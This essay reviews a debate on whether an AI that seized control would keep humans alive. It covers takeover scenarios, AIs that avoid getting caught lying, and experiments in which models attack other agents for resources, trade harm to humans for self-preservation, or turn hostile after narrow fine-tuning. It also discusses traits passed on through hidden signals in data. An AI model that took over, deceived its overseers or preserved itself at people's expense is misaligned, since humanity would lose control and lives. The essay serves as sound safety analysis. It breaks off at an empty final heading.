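We can learn little from the robot arm or the toe about a system that learns from billions of pages in which people describe their feelings. A reader of the debate argued that a language model starts out with roughly the range of kindness that people show on the internet and in books. Further training to be helpful and harmless then seems to make the model kinder, while training for other goals could make it less kind. Another reader doubted that a model's kind words come from a preference for kindness, as a person's often do.

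Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, accepts that imitation makes present models fairly benign. But in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, from February 2026, he argues that a superintelligence would lose this advantage. He says an AI can do impressive things either by copying skilled humans or by searching for actions that bring about the future it wants. An AI that copies humans also picks up some of their restraint, but the search for effective actions has none unless someone adds it, and it tends to turn a rule such as "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes thinks only the second method can take an AI far beyond human knowledge. He expects that either developers will adapt language models to rely on it or a different kind of AI will overtake language models.

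One commenter replied that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing part of language-model training, and that an AI that began by imitating people might learn to pursue goals and still have humanlike ones, as people do. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. To make progress, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks they would have to judge each idea by whether it helps to achieve something, and that over the centuries this would dilute whatever the models had learned from humans.

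This argument is more convincing for knowledge than for goals. An AI that wanted people to live would have a reason to protect that goal, since it would expect a version of itself without the goal to let them die. But another participant in the debate noted that this reasoning applies most clearly to an AI's most important goal. It is much less clear which goals last in a mind with many, and slight care for humans would by definition be a minor one.

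Whether a powerful AI would care about humans also depends on how training goes wrong. If developers aim for good behaviour and narrowly miss, the AI's goals would probably resemble human ones and include some concern for people. If the AI instead acquires unrelated goals and behaves well only because that suits its plans, its good behaviour is no evidence that it cares about people. Some readers thought this difference explained most of the disagreement between Christiano's side and Yudkowsky's.

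### Caring in the wrong way

Soares called the kindness Christiano described "pseudokindness", because he thought the word "kindness" carried too many associations. He granted that existing people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI used a trillionth of its resources to satisfy them in precisely the right way. But he thought very few of the possible ways to satisfy people are right.

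An AI might grant everyone's wishes, in which case only the most careful people would stay alive and well. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. People's wishes are often inconsistent, and people could agree to each of a series of changes that led to an outcome they would have rejected at the start. Soares thought the AI would need to work out what people would want if they were wiser, and he saw no reason to expect it to care about that in particular.

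He doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same money could help them develop until they learned the meaning of friendship. He guessed that people who met a young alien species would likewise try to teach it friendship rather than simply give it what it wanted.

Yudkowsky and Soares still make this argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement. They doubt that an AI would pick up minor preferences from its surroundings as people do, but suppose that one did come to care slightly about "free people getting what they want". It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Or it might leave everyone alone in a simulation, where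 the first person to master the controls could become a permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these scenarios as illustrations rather than predictions, and expect that an AI would never get that far.

Christiano answered that a kind agent would ask those it wanted to help. If people tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated the proposed help, most people would try something else. He asked Soares to imagine a weaker species that can talk and is waiting for humans to arrive. One member hopes the humans will leave the species a trillionth of the universe, while another is certain they will transform its society in a way as bad as murder. Christiano thought the second was wrong about humans, because people who try to respect somebody's wishes usually respect their autonomy too. Other participants noted that hardly anyone wants to die, so almost any measure of human wishes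 should reflect that. They also noted that an agent afraid of doing harm could leave the weaker species alone.

Leaving people alone would not be quite enough, since an AI's factories could heat the planet without interfering in human affairs. But it is a simple aim, and the AI would only have to extend it to its own pollution. Most of Soares's examples show that giving people a good future would be hard. They are weaker evidence that everyone would die, because for that to happen the AI would have to fail much more crudely to notice what people want.

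Habryka also raised a greater danger to human survival, which is that an AI might prefer something close to humans but better. He suggested that an AI trained to predict text might care most about minds ideally suited to producing internet text, and people are not. Another participant compared this with patriotism. Someone may love their country's culture but would probably leave it unrecognisable if they could rewrite every detail. The same participant added that most people would not take their friends apart and rebuild them to suit their own taste. Humanity's survival would then depend on whether the AI cared about the particular people who exist or only about the qualities it liked in them, because in the second case it might replace everybody.

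### Where Soares moved

Soares said the exchange was moving him towards the view that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them in some direction it preferred, rather than kill them. His reason was that preferences about existing agents might be a common result of fairly random drives, and he thought this argument supported at least a one-in-a-thousand level of belief. He was not sure what he would eventually conclude.

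He was also "somewhat persuaded" that saying everyone would die could mislead people if it didn't mention that an AI might store their minds and run them later. He considered adding footnotes about this, though he didn't think the prospect was very comforting. Earlier in the exchange, he had written that he had not really tried to quantify his confidence in his wider view and didn't know whether he would put it above 90 per cent.

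The later supplement is firmer, answering its title question with "Not in the way that matters" and treating an AI that keeps a few happy humans as a narrow and unlikely outcome. It does include the possibility that had swayed Soares, in an example of an AI that preserves an edited version of humanity.

### Would kindness survive reflection?

Habryka accepted that an AI of roughly human ability might share the human idea of kindness, but he doubted that the idea would last once the AI became far more intelligent and examined it. Words such as "agent", "existing" and "preference" work well enough in daily life, but a superintelligence might find them as confused as we find the old idea that spirits make plants grow. People who stopped believing in those spirits stopped being kind to them because they no longer thought there was anything to be kind to, not because they had become cruel.

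He thought his own values might change in a similar way. On reflection, he might give the people alive in 2022 no more weight than any other minds that could exist. He did not expect to feel that he had become less kind. Small differences in starting point could lead the idea to develop in thousands of different ways, and he expected few of them to protect present humans in a way he would endorse.

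Christiano replied that if reflection destroys special concern for those who already exist, then humans who thought for long enough would also give them up in favour of something better. He didn't believe people would abandon 99 per cent of their kindness in this way, and he thought impartiality between actual and possible beings was rare outside utilitarianism. Greenblatt agreed. He could imagine deciding, on reflection, that his own existence was a poor use of resources, but he would still want to preserve people who wished to go on living. He added that many agents will make binding commitments before they finish reflecting, so even an unstable preference could have lasting effects.

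Habryka said he was not describing utilitarians, and his comparison with spirits does not depend on impartiality. But the comparison fits human beings poorly. Science discarded spirits because they do not exist, and no discovery could show an AI that the people it had just taken over from do not exist. A superintelligence might well decide that "preference" is a crude description of what goes on in a brain, but it could still tell that those people were trying to stay alive. Habryka's uncertainty about whether it would keep caring about that does seem justified.

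### Would competition remove it?

Later AIs may not be kind even if some early ones are. One participant in the debate expected many AIs with different traits to build successors and compete for resources. After enough generations, the AIs best at seizing resources would dominate, and any slight concern for humans could disappear unless the AIs learned to cooperate first.

Greenblatt doubted that selection would work against such a small motive, because an AI that wants long-run power for the sake of humans can do whatever a purely selfish AI would do to get it. A simple calculation supports him if the AI's only disadvantage is what it eventually spends on humans. If one group of AIs gave up a trillionth of its growth in each generation and was otherwise equal to its rivals, it would take about 700 billion generations to fall to half their size. If it gave up a millionth, it would still take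 about 700,000 generations.

His opponent replied that this assumes the AIs plan well. Early AIs might be as short-sighted and inconsistent as people are, and then ruthless ones would do better than ones distracted by caring about humans. Another reader imagined AIs deliberately adopting the motto that winning is the only thing. This would take very little thought and could eliminate a slight concern for humans much faster than natural selection would.

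Greenblatt also conceded that in an all-out race, an AI that gave only a millionth or a billionth of its concern to humans might not be able to spare the resources to save them, though he was fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate first. But his main argument is a better reason to expect an AI's concern for humans to survive the race than to expect humans to survive it. A patient AI could keep that concern while acting exactly like its rivals until the race was over, and by then everyone might be dead.

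### How models weigh human lives

These arguments are about minds nobody has built, but we can at least study current AI systems to see what training on human text produces. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it preferred, and repeated the question with the order reversed.

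From the answers they estimated a value μ for each outcome, with a spread σ to allow for inconsistency. The model's chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the gap between two values into a probability. A large gap makes the choice nearly certain, and no gap makes it a coin toss. Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triplets were circular, with a model preferring x to y, y to z and z to x.

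The fitted values also give exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. Mazeika and colleagues reported that some models valued themselves above humans. The Center for AI Safety, where Mazeika works, has since used the method to measure how newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, value different countries and companies, among other things.

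However, the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. A critic reran part of the study on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with a reworded prompt and found much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions. In one comparison, the critic found that GPT-4o-mini chose $30 over saved lives with the original wording, but chose the lives more than 99.9 per cent of the time with the new wording. The study's first author replied that he had got a different result with the original wording.

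Even a reliable exchange rate would not be enough to predict whether a model would spare humanity, because it measures something closer to fixed-value care than to fixed-share care. A model that ranked its own existence above many human lives might still save everyone if it had to give up almost nothing to do so. Even if a model valued people highly, it might abandon them if that gained it enough galaxies.

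### What models give to a weaker party

The dictator game comes closer to the situation after a takeover. One player divides a sum of money, and the other has to accept whatever is left. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) notes that, because the recipient can't reject the offer or retaliate, any gift must come from generosity, fairness or concern. That makes the game suitable for studying whether an AI would help people who could offer it nothing. The paper also warns that slight changes in a prompt can significantly change a model's decisions.

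Researchers can also shift the results on purpose. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models between $5 and $15 to divide and used two methods to induce sadness in them. Models that reason before answering gave more when "sad", as people tend to, while the effect on other models was weaker and less consistent. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) used a pot of $100 and pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they called the model a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. Because researchers can change a model's generosity with one word or an induced mood, its generosity in these experiments is a poor guide to what it would want if nobody were instructing it.

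The amounts are also far too coarse to detect very slight care. All these games use whole dollars, so the smallest possible gift from $100 is 1 per cent, which is ten million times the billionth that might preserve a living Earth. A model that cared about the other player at a level of one in a million would keep the whole $100, just like a model that did not care at all.

Other experiments give the AI something to lose. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed two AI agents in a simulated world where energy was running out. Each agent could share its energy with the other or attack to take the other's. In one version, the prompt presented the situation as a game.

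| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Shared, standard prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with only six trials for each model and prompt, in which case 16.7 per cent would be a single trial. GPT-4o's attacks are still striking, and so is how rare they became when the prompt called the world a game. Three of the five models neither attacked nor shared under the standard prompt, which looks more like indifference than hostility, and an indifferent AI is what Soares fears. But the weaker party was another AI agent, and both agents were desperate, whereas an AI deciding whether to preserve humanity would have resources to spare.

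*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) studied how models in a simulation chose between preserving themselves and avoiding harm to humans, and counted each model's transgressions. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 24.7 and DeepSeek-R1-70B averaged 18, compared with 0.3 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and none for Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B. All four survived in nearly every run, so the models that transgressed the most had no visible survival advantage. These models are old, but the two Gemini results still show that one developer can produce both extremes. The rest of training seems to change a lot about whatever kindness models absorb from human writing.

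### How narrow training turns a model hostile

The best evidence that an AI's goodwill can be fragile comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a small set of examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained unexplained security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. Some of its answers to harmless questions unrelated to code also included the claim that AIs should enslave humans. It gave malicious answers to 20 per cent of a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

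Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, and they ran comparisons to find the cause. Training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. They concluded that the model was responding to the apparent intention behind the code, as if it had learned that it was an assistant that secretly harms people. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models but rose to about 50 per cent in the more capable GPT-4.1. It also appeared in a model that had never been trained to be helpful or harmless, so such training isn't the cause.

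The hostility can pass from one model to another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a model misaligned by the same method and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but another model trained on the remaining numbers could still become misaligned. If AIs produce the training data for their successors, a hostile trait could spread without anyone noticing it in the data.

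Christiano's hope that human writing will make AIs kind has also been tested directly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose early training differed in its text about AI. The one trained on extra text about well-behaved AIs was much less misaligned before fine-tuning, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or tips for extreme sports. Training text can improve a model's ordinary behaviour without making that behaviour hard to undo.

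These findings support part of each side's case. A model trained on human text and then on good conduct usually behaves well, as Christiano expected, and its good behaviour seems to form a general character. But because the behaviour is connected in this way, training on a few thousand examples can damage all of it at once. The experiments also make spite, which Christiano had set aside, seem less far-fetched. Still, Betley and colleagues describe the bad behaviour as diffuse and without a goal, so a model that praises slavery in one answer in five may have no lasting plan to bring it about.

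### What such tests can show about a superintelligence

Tests on present models can refute sweeping claims, and they make it hard to maintain that training on human text never produces kind behaviour, or that such behaviour is secure once learned. They can also show which training methods make it more durable. But they can't measure what a superintelligence would want, because the changes that Byrnes, Habryka and Greenblatt's critics worry about come later, when an AI has learned far more than people know, examined its own goals and competed with similar AIs. Models also behave differently when the stakes seem unreal, as GPT-4o's response to the word "game" suggests, and no laboratory can give a model real power over everyone on Earth to find out what it would do.

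None of these experiments tests whether a model would preserve humanity if that required only a tiny sacrifice. A direct test would have to offer sacrifices much smaller than 1 per cent of the model's wealth, down to a billionth or a trillionth, and vary the total wealth separately from the share. It would include the option of replacing people with something the model liked better, and researchers would repeat it with different wording and after narrow fine-tuning. If a model would give up a billionth of its wealth to keep humans when that billionth was a few stars, but not when it was four galaxies, its care would be fixed-value rather than fixed-share.

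## Could an AI that does not care still have reasons to keep humans?

Greenblatt concluded that everyone would die under all-powerful AIs that don't care about humans, unless the AIs had some outside incentive to keep people alive. Humans might do useful work or be worth studying. Other powerful beings might reward an AI for sparing humans, or trade with it to acquire them.

The incentive would not have to be strong. Suppose an AI sees a probability p that keeping humans will earn it a fraction V of its resources, and keeping them takes a fraction c. It gains on average if

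pV > c.

If c, the share of its resources that the AI gives up to keep humans, is a billionth, then a one-in-a-million chance of gaining 1 per cent in return is more than enough reason to keep them. This holds even for an AI with linear returns, which would be the hardest kind to satisfy if slight care were its only motive, because the reward comes in the same resources that it gives up.

### Trade

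Yudkowsky uses two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, to explain the case for trade. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Freedonia is faster at making both.

| Hours of labour | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To make 30 of each alone | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

In the last row, Freedonia bakes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, which saves both countries time. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could bake 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5, so both gain from trading at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog. Economists call this comparative advantage. People who hope to trade with a superintelligence expect humans to be in Sylvania's position, worse at everything but still worth trading with.

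The result assumes that each country keeps its workers and its land. Sylvania can't end up worse off by trading, because without trade it would still have its fields and ovens. But an AI might want the fields for the sunlight that falls on them. Growing one person's food takes about 100,000 watts of sunlight. If the AI could use that energy to do the work of a million people, a person's labour would be worth a millionth of the sunlight that feeds them. The AI would get far more by taking the sunlight than by trading for the labour.

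Something similar happened to horses after the car. They could pull as well as ever, but their work was no longer worth the price of their hay and stabling. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Yudkowsky adds that Europeans in the Americas could gain more from taking land than from trading with the people who lived on it. Trade can protect a weaker people as long as the stronger side profits from it, as the fur trade protected the Cree.

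Unlike horses, though, people own the Earth. If an AI respected their property, they could live very well by selling it a little ore or sunlight. In a reply to Yudkowsky, Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, suggested that an AI might respect human property because fighting has drawbacks. He added that Yudkowsky's essay does not prove trade would fail.

Barnett is right that an AI would have to compare what it could get by trading with what it could get by force, minus the damage from the war. Earth is such a small prize that even a little damage could make trade the better choice. If working around people would delay an AI's expansion by a month, a war that delayed it by two months would be worse. But humans could do less damage as the AI gets stronger, and a patient AI can wait for the best time to attack. This reason to keep humans is strongest while AIs still depend on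 human factories and power stations. It is much weaker after a takeover, when the AI has already done most of the fighting.

People might use the early period to get a promise from the AI. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, argues that a superintelligence would have no human sense of honour and no practical reason to keep its word, since nobody could punish it. It also argues that the AI would have no reason to spend a substantial fraction of the universe on humans, but this matters little if the promise is to spend only a billionth. An AI would give up almost nothing by keeping such a promise, so it might do so if it worried even slightly about how other AIs would react to a breach.

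### Curiosity

An AI might also keep people for what it could learn from them. Elon Musk made this the safety plan of his company xAI when he launched it in 2023. He predicted that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", and added that "Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars". The blogger Scott Alexander quotes both remarks in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023).

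Musk repeated this view in an interview with biographer Walter Isaacson, recorded in August 2026 and released in October. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), he said that a curious AI might prefer to see humans keep developing and spread to other planets. In 虎嗅网's Chinese translation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he argued that such an AI would see human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution, far richer in information than a dead universe. He expected it to treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, by marking out a boundary and letting them live their lives. In an interview released on 1 December, he suggested that humans might be only the start-up program for digital superintelligence and hoped that it would guard them, according to a second translation by 虎嗅网 (2026).

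Chimpanzees are an awkward comparison for him. They are endangered, largely because people clear their forests and hunt them. Curiosity also led researchers to keep more than a thousand of them in American laboratories by the 1990s, and to infect some with hepatitis and HIV. Jane Goodall's curiosity about wild chimpanzees did help to protect them, but she also came to care about them.

Alexander makes the same point about fruit flies, which many scientists find interesting but treat badly. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, and make half of humanity miserable to compare them with the rest. It might also lose interest. Alexander notes that scientists have built colonies of contented rats, but went back to other experiments once they had seen what happened. He predicted that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals and run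 mostly crude simulations to learn how intelligent life works, then take Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. Yudkowsky and Soares agree in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, arguing that healthy, free people are an inefficient means of discovering truths.

Alexander also doubts that developers could give an AI the kind of curiosity they intend. They can reward it for acting curious, but several different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the Solar System would explore eagerly at first, but it might later empty the Solar System so that no atom's position remained unknown. An AI that valued complexity might prefer random noise to people, since noise is harder to predict.

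An AI that isn't curious by nature might still study people if it expected to meet aliens, some of them dangerous. Humanity would be its only nearby example of how a species evolves and then builds the machines that replace it. Even an AI that wanted only gold atoms might study people for that reason, and some supporters of this argument think the subject could occupy it for billions of years. Critics reply that each study would teach it less than the last. It could also learn about aliens by examining other AIs, which may vary more than humans do, or by designing new creatures and testing its theories on them. Even if it did keep people to study, it wouldn't need to give them long or pleasant lives.

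The best argument for keeping people alive is that the AI couldn't get them back. They may carry information that it does not yet know how to record, and it can't predict which questions it will want to ask in a million years, so a careful AI would keep more than it needed at the time. But this only protects against poor records, so it becomes less valuable as scanning improves. Curiosity gives an AI a good reason to scan everyone and perhaps to keep some people in shelters, but hardly any reason to leave 8 billion people free on a living Earth.

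### Aliens and other AIs

An AI that expects to meet powerful aliens might want a record of treating weaker beings well, in case it turns out to be the weaker party. For that record to help, the aliens would have to find out what happened on Earth, and the AI would control the evidence. It could forge a history, or grow new humans and present them as survivors. The aliens would also have to care how the AI had treated humans. States have often kept their promises to equals while cheating the weak. The United States ratified more than 360 treaties with Native nations and broke many of them, but European investors kept lending to it.

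Other AIs on Earth would be harder to deceive, because they would have watched the takeover. If an AI broke its word to humans as soon as they were helpless, its allies would see how it treats partners it no longer needs. Suppose its alliances were worth a tenth of its resources, and betraying humanity raised its chance of losing them by one in a million. The expected loss would be a ten-millionth of its resources, a hundred times what a living Earth might take. But the allies might not expect the same treatment themselves if they all believed that humans were not owed honest dealing, as colonial powers believed of many of the peoples they dealt with.

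An AI could also keep humans to trade with an alien civilisation that valued people for their own sake. Stored scans of people take up almost no material, so if the AI had already made them, even a remote chance of finding a buyer would be reason enough to keep them.

### Acausal trade

Some possible partners could never meet or communicate with the AI. A deal with them would be acausal trade, in which each side acts on its prediction of the other.

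The idea is easiest to follow with identical twins who think exactly alike and sit in separate rooms. Each has a dollar and can either keep it or give it up, in which case the other twin receives $10. Neither can influence the other, but each knows that the other will reason the same way and reach the same answer. So they will make the same choice, and end up with $10 each if they give or $1 each if they keep. Many people conclude that the twins should give. Others argue that each twin should keep the dollar, because doing so leaves that twin a dollar richer whatever the other does.

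Agents that are not alike could make the same sort of deal if they understood each other well enough:

1. Each has something that the other wants and can supply it at little loss to itself.
2. Each can work out how the other makes decisions.
3. Each adopts the rule of giving only if it predicts that the other follows a matching rule.
4. Both predictions come out positive, so both give, and both are better off.

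The relevant deal is between humans in a world where AI development went well and a misaligned AI in a world where it went badly. The humans devote some resources to what the AI wants, and in return the AI leaves the humans in its own world alone. The two worlds might be Everett branches, the parallel histories that exist if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true.

Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* warns against thinking that agents who reason like this are friendly to one another. It responds to suggestions that a paperclip maximiser might leave humanity a few stars on game-theoretic grounds. An agent that reasons this way still gives up resources only in return for something it values, so somebody has to offer it such a thing in exchange for the stars.

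### Simulations that reward mercy

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) describes what that offer could be. If humans somewhere build a safe superintelligence and settle much of the universe, Matolcsi wants them to simulate many societies that are about to build AI. The simulations should be convincing enough to fool an AI that is only just able to take over. When an AI in a simulation takes over, the humans watch what it does.

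To earn the reward, the AI must leave people unharmed and prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival. It must also rewrite itself so that it will let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. The humans running the simulation then reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people, or investigates whether it is in a simulation before it has committed itself, it can get at most a server to run on.

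An AI that took over the real Earth could not be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations. Let p be the probability it assigns to being in one. By sparing people, it gains ten planets if it is simulated and loses one if it is not, so it should spare them if

10p > 1 − p,

which is true when p is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Even an AI that cared only about paperclips would accept, since it can make paperclips from any planet.

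An AI that protected people would give up more than one planet, because protecting them would also delay it. Matolcsi puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in a hundred million. His figure is higher than Ord's because it allows for expanding aliens claiming territory in the meantime. Matolcsi proposes that humans promise each AI well over what it expected to lose, and he thinks enough people would contribute for the amount given to reach about one part in ten million of humanity's resources.

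The total bill depends on how often civilisations like ours succeed. Suppose a fraction q of them do, and that sparing people takes a fraction c of what an AI could otherwise have had. If every world has the same resources, the simulations persuade an AI with linear returns only if each successful civilisation pays out, in total, more than

c × (1 − q) ÷ q

of everything it has. Running more simulations doesn't change this total. It makes each AI more likely to be in a simulation, so the humans can offer each one less. If c is a billionth and one civilisation in ten succeeds, the bill is nine billionths. If one in a million succeeds, it is a thousandth. If only one in a billion succeeds, the bill is everything the civilisation owns.

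### Would the AI believe it?

Soares suspects that the fraction of Everett branches that turn out well is far too small. Matolcsi quotes him as pointing out that someone can reasonably give humanity a 20 per cent chance without 20 per cent of branches turning out well, because facts that nobody knows yet, such as how hard alignment is, may already have decided the outcome in nearly all of them. If success depended on 75 quantum coin flips all landing heads, only one branch in about 4 × 10²² would succeed. Even by offering everything they had, the successful branches would struggle to secure a single star for humanity in the failed ones.

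Matolcsi replies that the AI should look beyond the branches that split off from today, because any civilisation roughly like ours could be running the simulation, including one whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago. This is a good answer unless alignment is so hard that almost none of those civilisations had a real chance of solving it.

The survivors would also have to be willing to give up resources, and they would gain nothing from it, because their own Earth would already be safe. Soares guessed that they would prefer to keep the resources. He thought one big universe would be more than twice as much fun as two small ones, since people can enjoy each other's company only if they are in the same place. But company can hardly matter that much at such a scale, because someone with a trillion neighbours would barely notice a trillion more. Matolcsi answers that many people would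 give up a few planets to save other people's children, and that a small minority could supply all the resources the plan needs. He says he would contribute, and he published the plan partly so that a future AI could read it and take the offer seriously.

A harder problem is that the AI can't know who its simulators would be. Soares saw no reason why simulations should reward an AI "for being nice to the monkeys". Historians with no interest in rewarding anyone might run them, or other AIs that want to see how a rival behaves. Some simulators could reward an AI for killing people quickly. Matolcsi admits that an AI might be so unsure who was simulating it that it ignored all the possible simulators. He considers this unlikely, because the descendants of a species that nearly lost control of its AI would have an unusually good reason to simulate that moment.

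That seems too confident. Humanity's descendants may well be the most likely simulators whose wishes are known, but an AI would still be guessing at the motives of beings it had never observed, and the physics of their universe might differ from its own. The argument holds despite this uncertainty only because sparing humans would take so little of the AI's resources. If rewards for mercy are even slightly more likely than equal rewards for killing, the difference could be worth more than a billionth of those resources.

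Some AIs might dismiss the idea, as many shrewd people would. Matolcsi would also reduce the reward for each death, but that would hardly restrain an AI still fighting for control. His plan offers more protection to whoever is alive when the fighting stops.

### Several bidders

Matolcsi would pay an AI ten planets for leaving people alone and another ten for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants don't really object to. If the AI killed everyone physically but ran them as uploads, he would pay two. An AI that expected these payments would get eight more planets for a living Earth than for uploads. But a living Earth could delay the AI's expansion enough to lose it about four galaxies, so an AI with linear returns would choose the uploads. For it to choose a living Earth instead, Matolcsi's promise to compensate AIs for delay would have to cover the difference.

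Other bidders, such as a historian or an alien collector, might be content with scans instead of living people. Suppose an AI sees one chance in 1,000 that somebody will pay it the equivalent of a millionth of its own resources for scans of humanity, and one chance in 100,000 that somebody will pay a further millionth for people whose lives it never interrupted. The scans are then worth a billionth of its resources, perhaps a thousand times what it would use to make and store them. The uninterrupted lives are worth only a hundredth of a billionth, much less than the AI would give up by keeping Earth habitable, so it would scan everyone and use the planet for something else.

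Scans also suit a seller because the AI could copy them and sell humanity to a zoo, an experimenter and a buyer who wanted people altered, all at once. When Greenblatt suggested that AIs might sell backups of people to aliens, Soares replied that the aliens might distort people's minds before restoring them, or that people might wake in an alien zoo billions of years later. He also found the outcome rather specific.

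Kind bidders could try to steer an AI towards keeping a living Earth by offering more for living people than for scans. If they offered the same for both, every AI would have a reason to scan its humans and take their planet. But if they offered nothing for scans, an AI unwilling to give up the resources a living Earth needs would have no reason to keep anyone in any form. Matolcsi's offer of two planets for uploads is a compromise between these extremes. Kind bidders could not stop others from bidding, however, and an AI that did not care about humans would have no objection to selling them to someone cruel.

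## What odds of survival have been given, and what do they rest on?

Several researchers have estimated how humanity would fare after an AI takeover. Unless stated otherwise, the percentages below are for what happens once a takeover has occurred, not for how likely one is. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely could still expect it to kill everyone if it happened.

### Greenblatt's calculation

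Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes give the most detailed estimate. He guessed that extinction is about 25 per cent likely and that, on average across the possible outcomes, about half of all living people would die. He called the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but he listed his inputs, so anyone can change them.

He began with industrial expansion. He thought it 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared or because someone would reward them. He put the chance that a small motive would not be enough at 20 per cent, for example because the AIs were impatient or locked in a race. The chance of a motive that works is then

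0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

which he rounded to 70 per cent. He also saw a 30 per cent chance of a large motive, one worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. This lowered the chance of failure from 20 to 15 per cent and raised the result to about 72 per cent. A few AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, which helps a little more. He ended with a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

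Greenblatt doesn't explain the 15 per cent, but it equals the chance that the AIs have no motive at all, the case in which he thinks everyone would die. The other 10 per cent would then be cases in which the AIs' motive is insufficient but some people survive the expansion anyway.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die in expectation, including the extinction cases |
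| AIs that want people dead or drastically changed | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the extinction cases |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die in expectation |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die in expectation |

The figures for the takeover itself apply only if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, so adding the rows slightly overstates the total, but by much less than the uncertainty in the guesses. Greenblatt supposed that about 35 per cent of people would die in the 75 per cent of cases without extinction. Expected deaths are then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 per cent of people.

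The fact that preserving humanity would take few resources mainly affects the first row. If the AIs were certain to protect people from their factories, there would still be a 9 per cent chance of extinction from the other two rows, and about a quarter of people would still die in the takeover.

Several readers thought that last figure was far too low. One suggested that an AI could take over by starting a nuclear war. Greenblatt replied that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity, and that human coups usually kill few people. Other readers pointed out that the comparison with coups is weak because coup leaders generally need a population to rule and an AI would not. Greenblatt's better argument was that an AI that can build up power gradually may gain nothing from killing people early, when they could still fight back.

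### How his numbers have moved

In later comments, Greenblatt estimated two motives separately. He gave the 35 per cent chance already mentioned that AIs would care enough about humans for their own sake, and a 75 per cent chance that acausal trade would provide a sufficient incentive, if the AIs care about such trade and nobody offers them more for some other outcome.

If the two sources of motive were independent, the chance of having at least one would be

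1 − 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.84,

almost exactly his original 85 per cent. But this ignores the conditions he attached to trade. If each condition had a 70 per cent chance of holding, trade would supply the motive only 37 per cent of the time, and the combined figure would fall to 59 per cent. The sources are not independent either. Greenblatt agreed that if humans, on reflection, turned out not to care about rescuing other humans, this would be evidence against both.

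He also raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something equally bad to them, to perhaps 35 per cent. He put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at 25 per cent. If the 25 per cent covers industrial expansion alone, as it seems to, adding the other two causes brings the total to about a third.

His first estimate of the chance of extinction was also about a third. In 2023, in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50 per cent chance that AIs would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a two-thirds chance that they would then kill the rest. He later lowered the 50 per cent to 20. Using much the same arguments, he has therefore put the chance of extinction anywhere from under 20 per cent to about a third.

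### Other estimates

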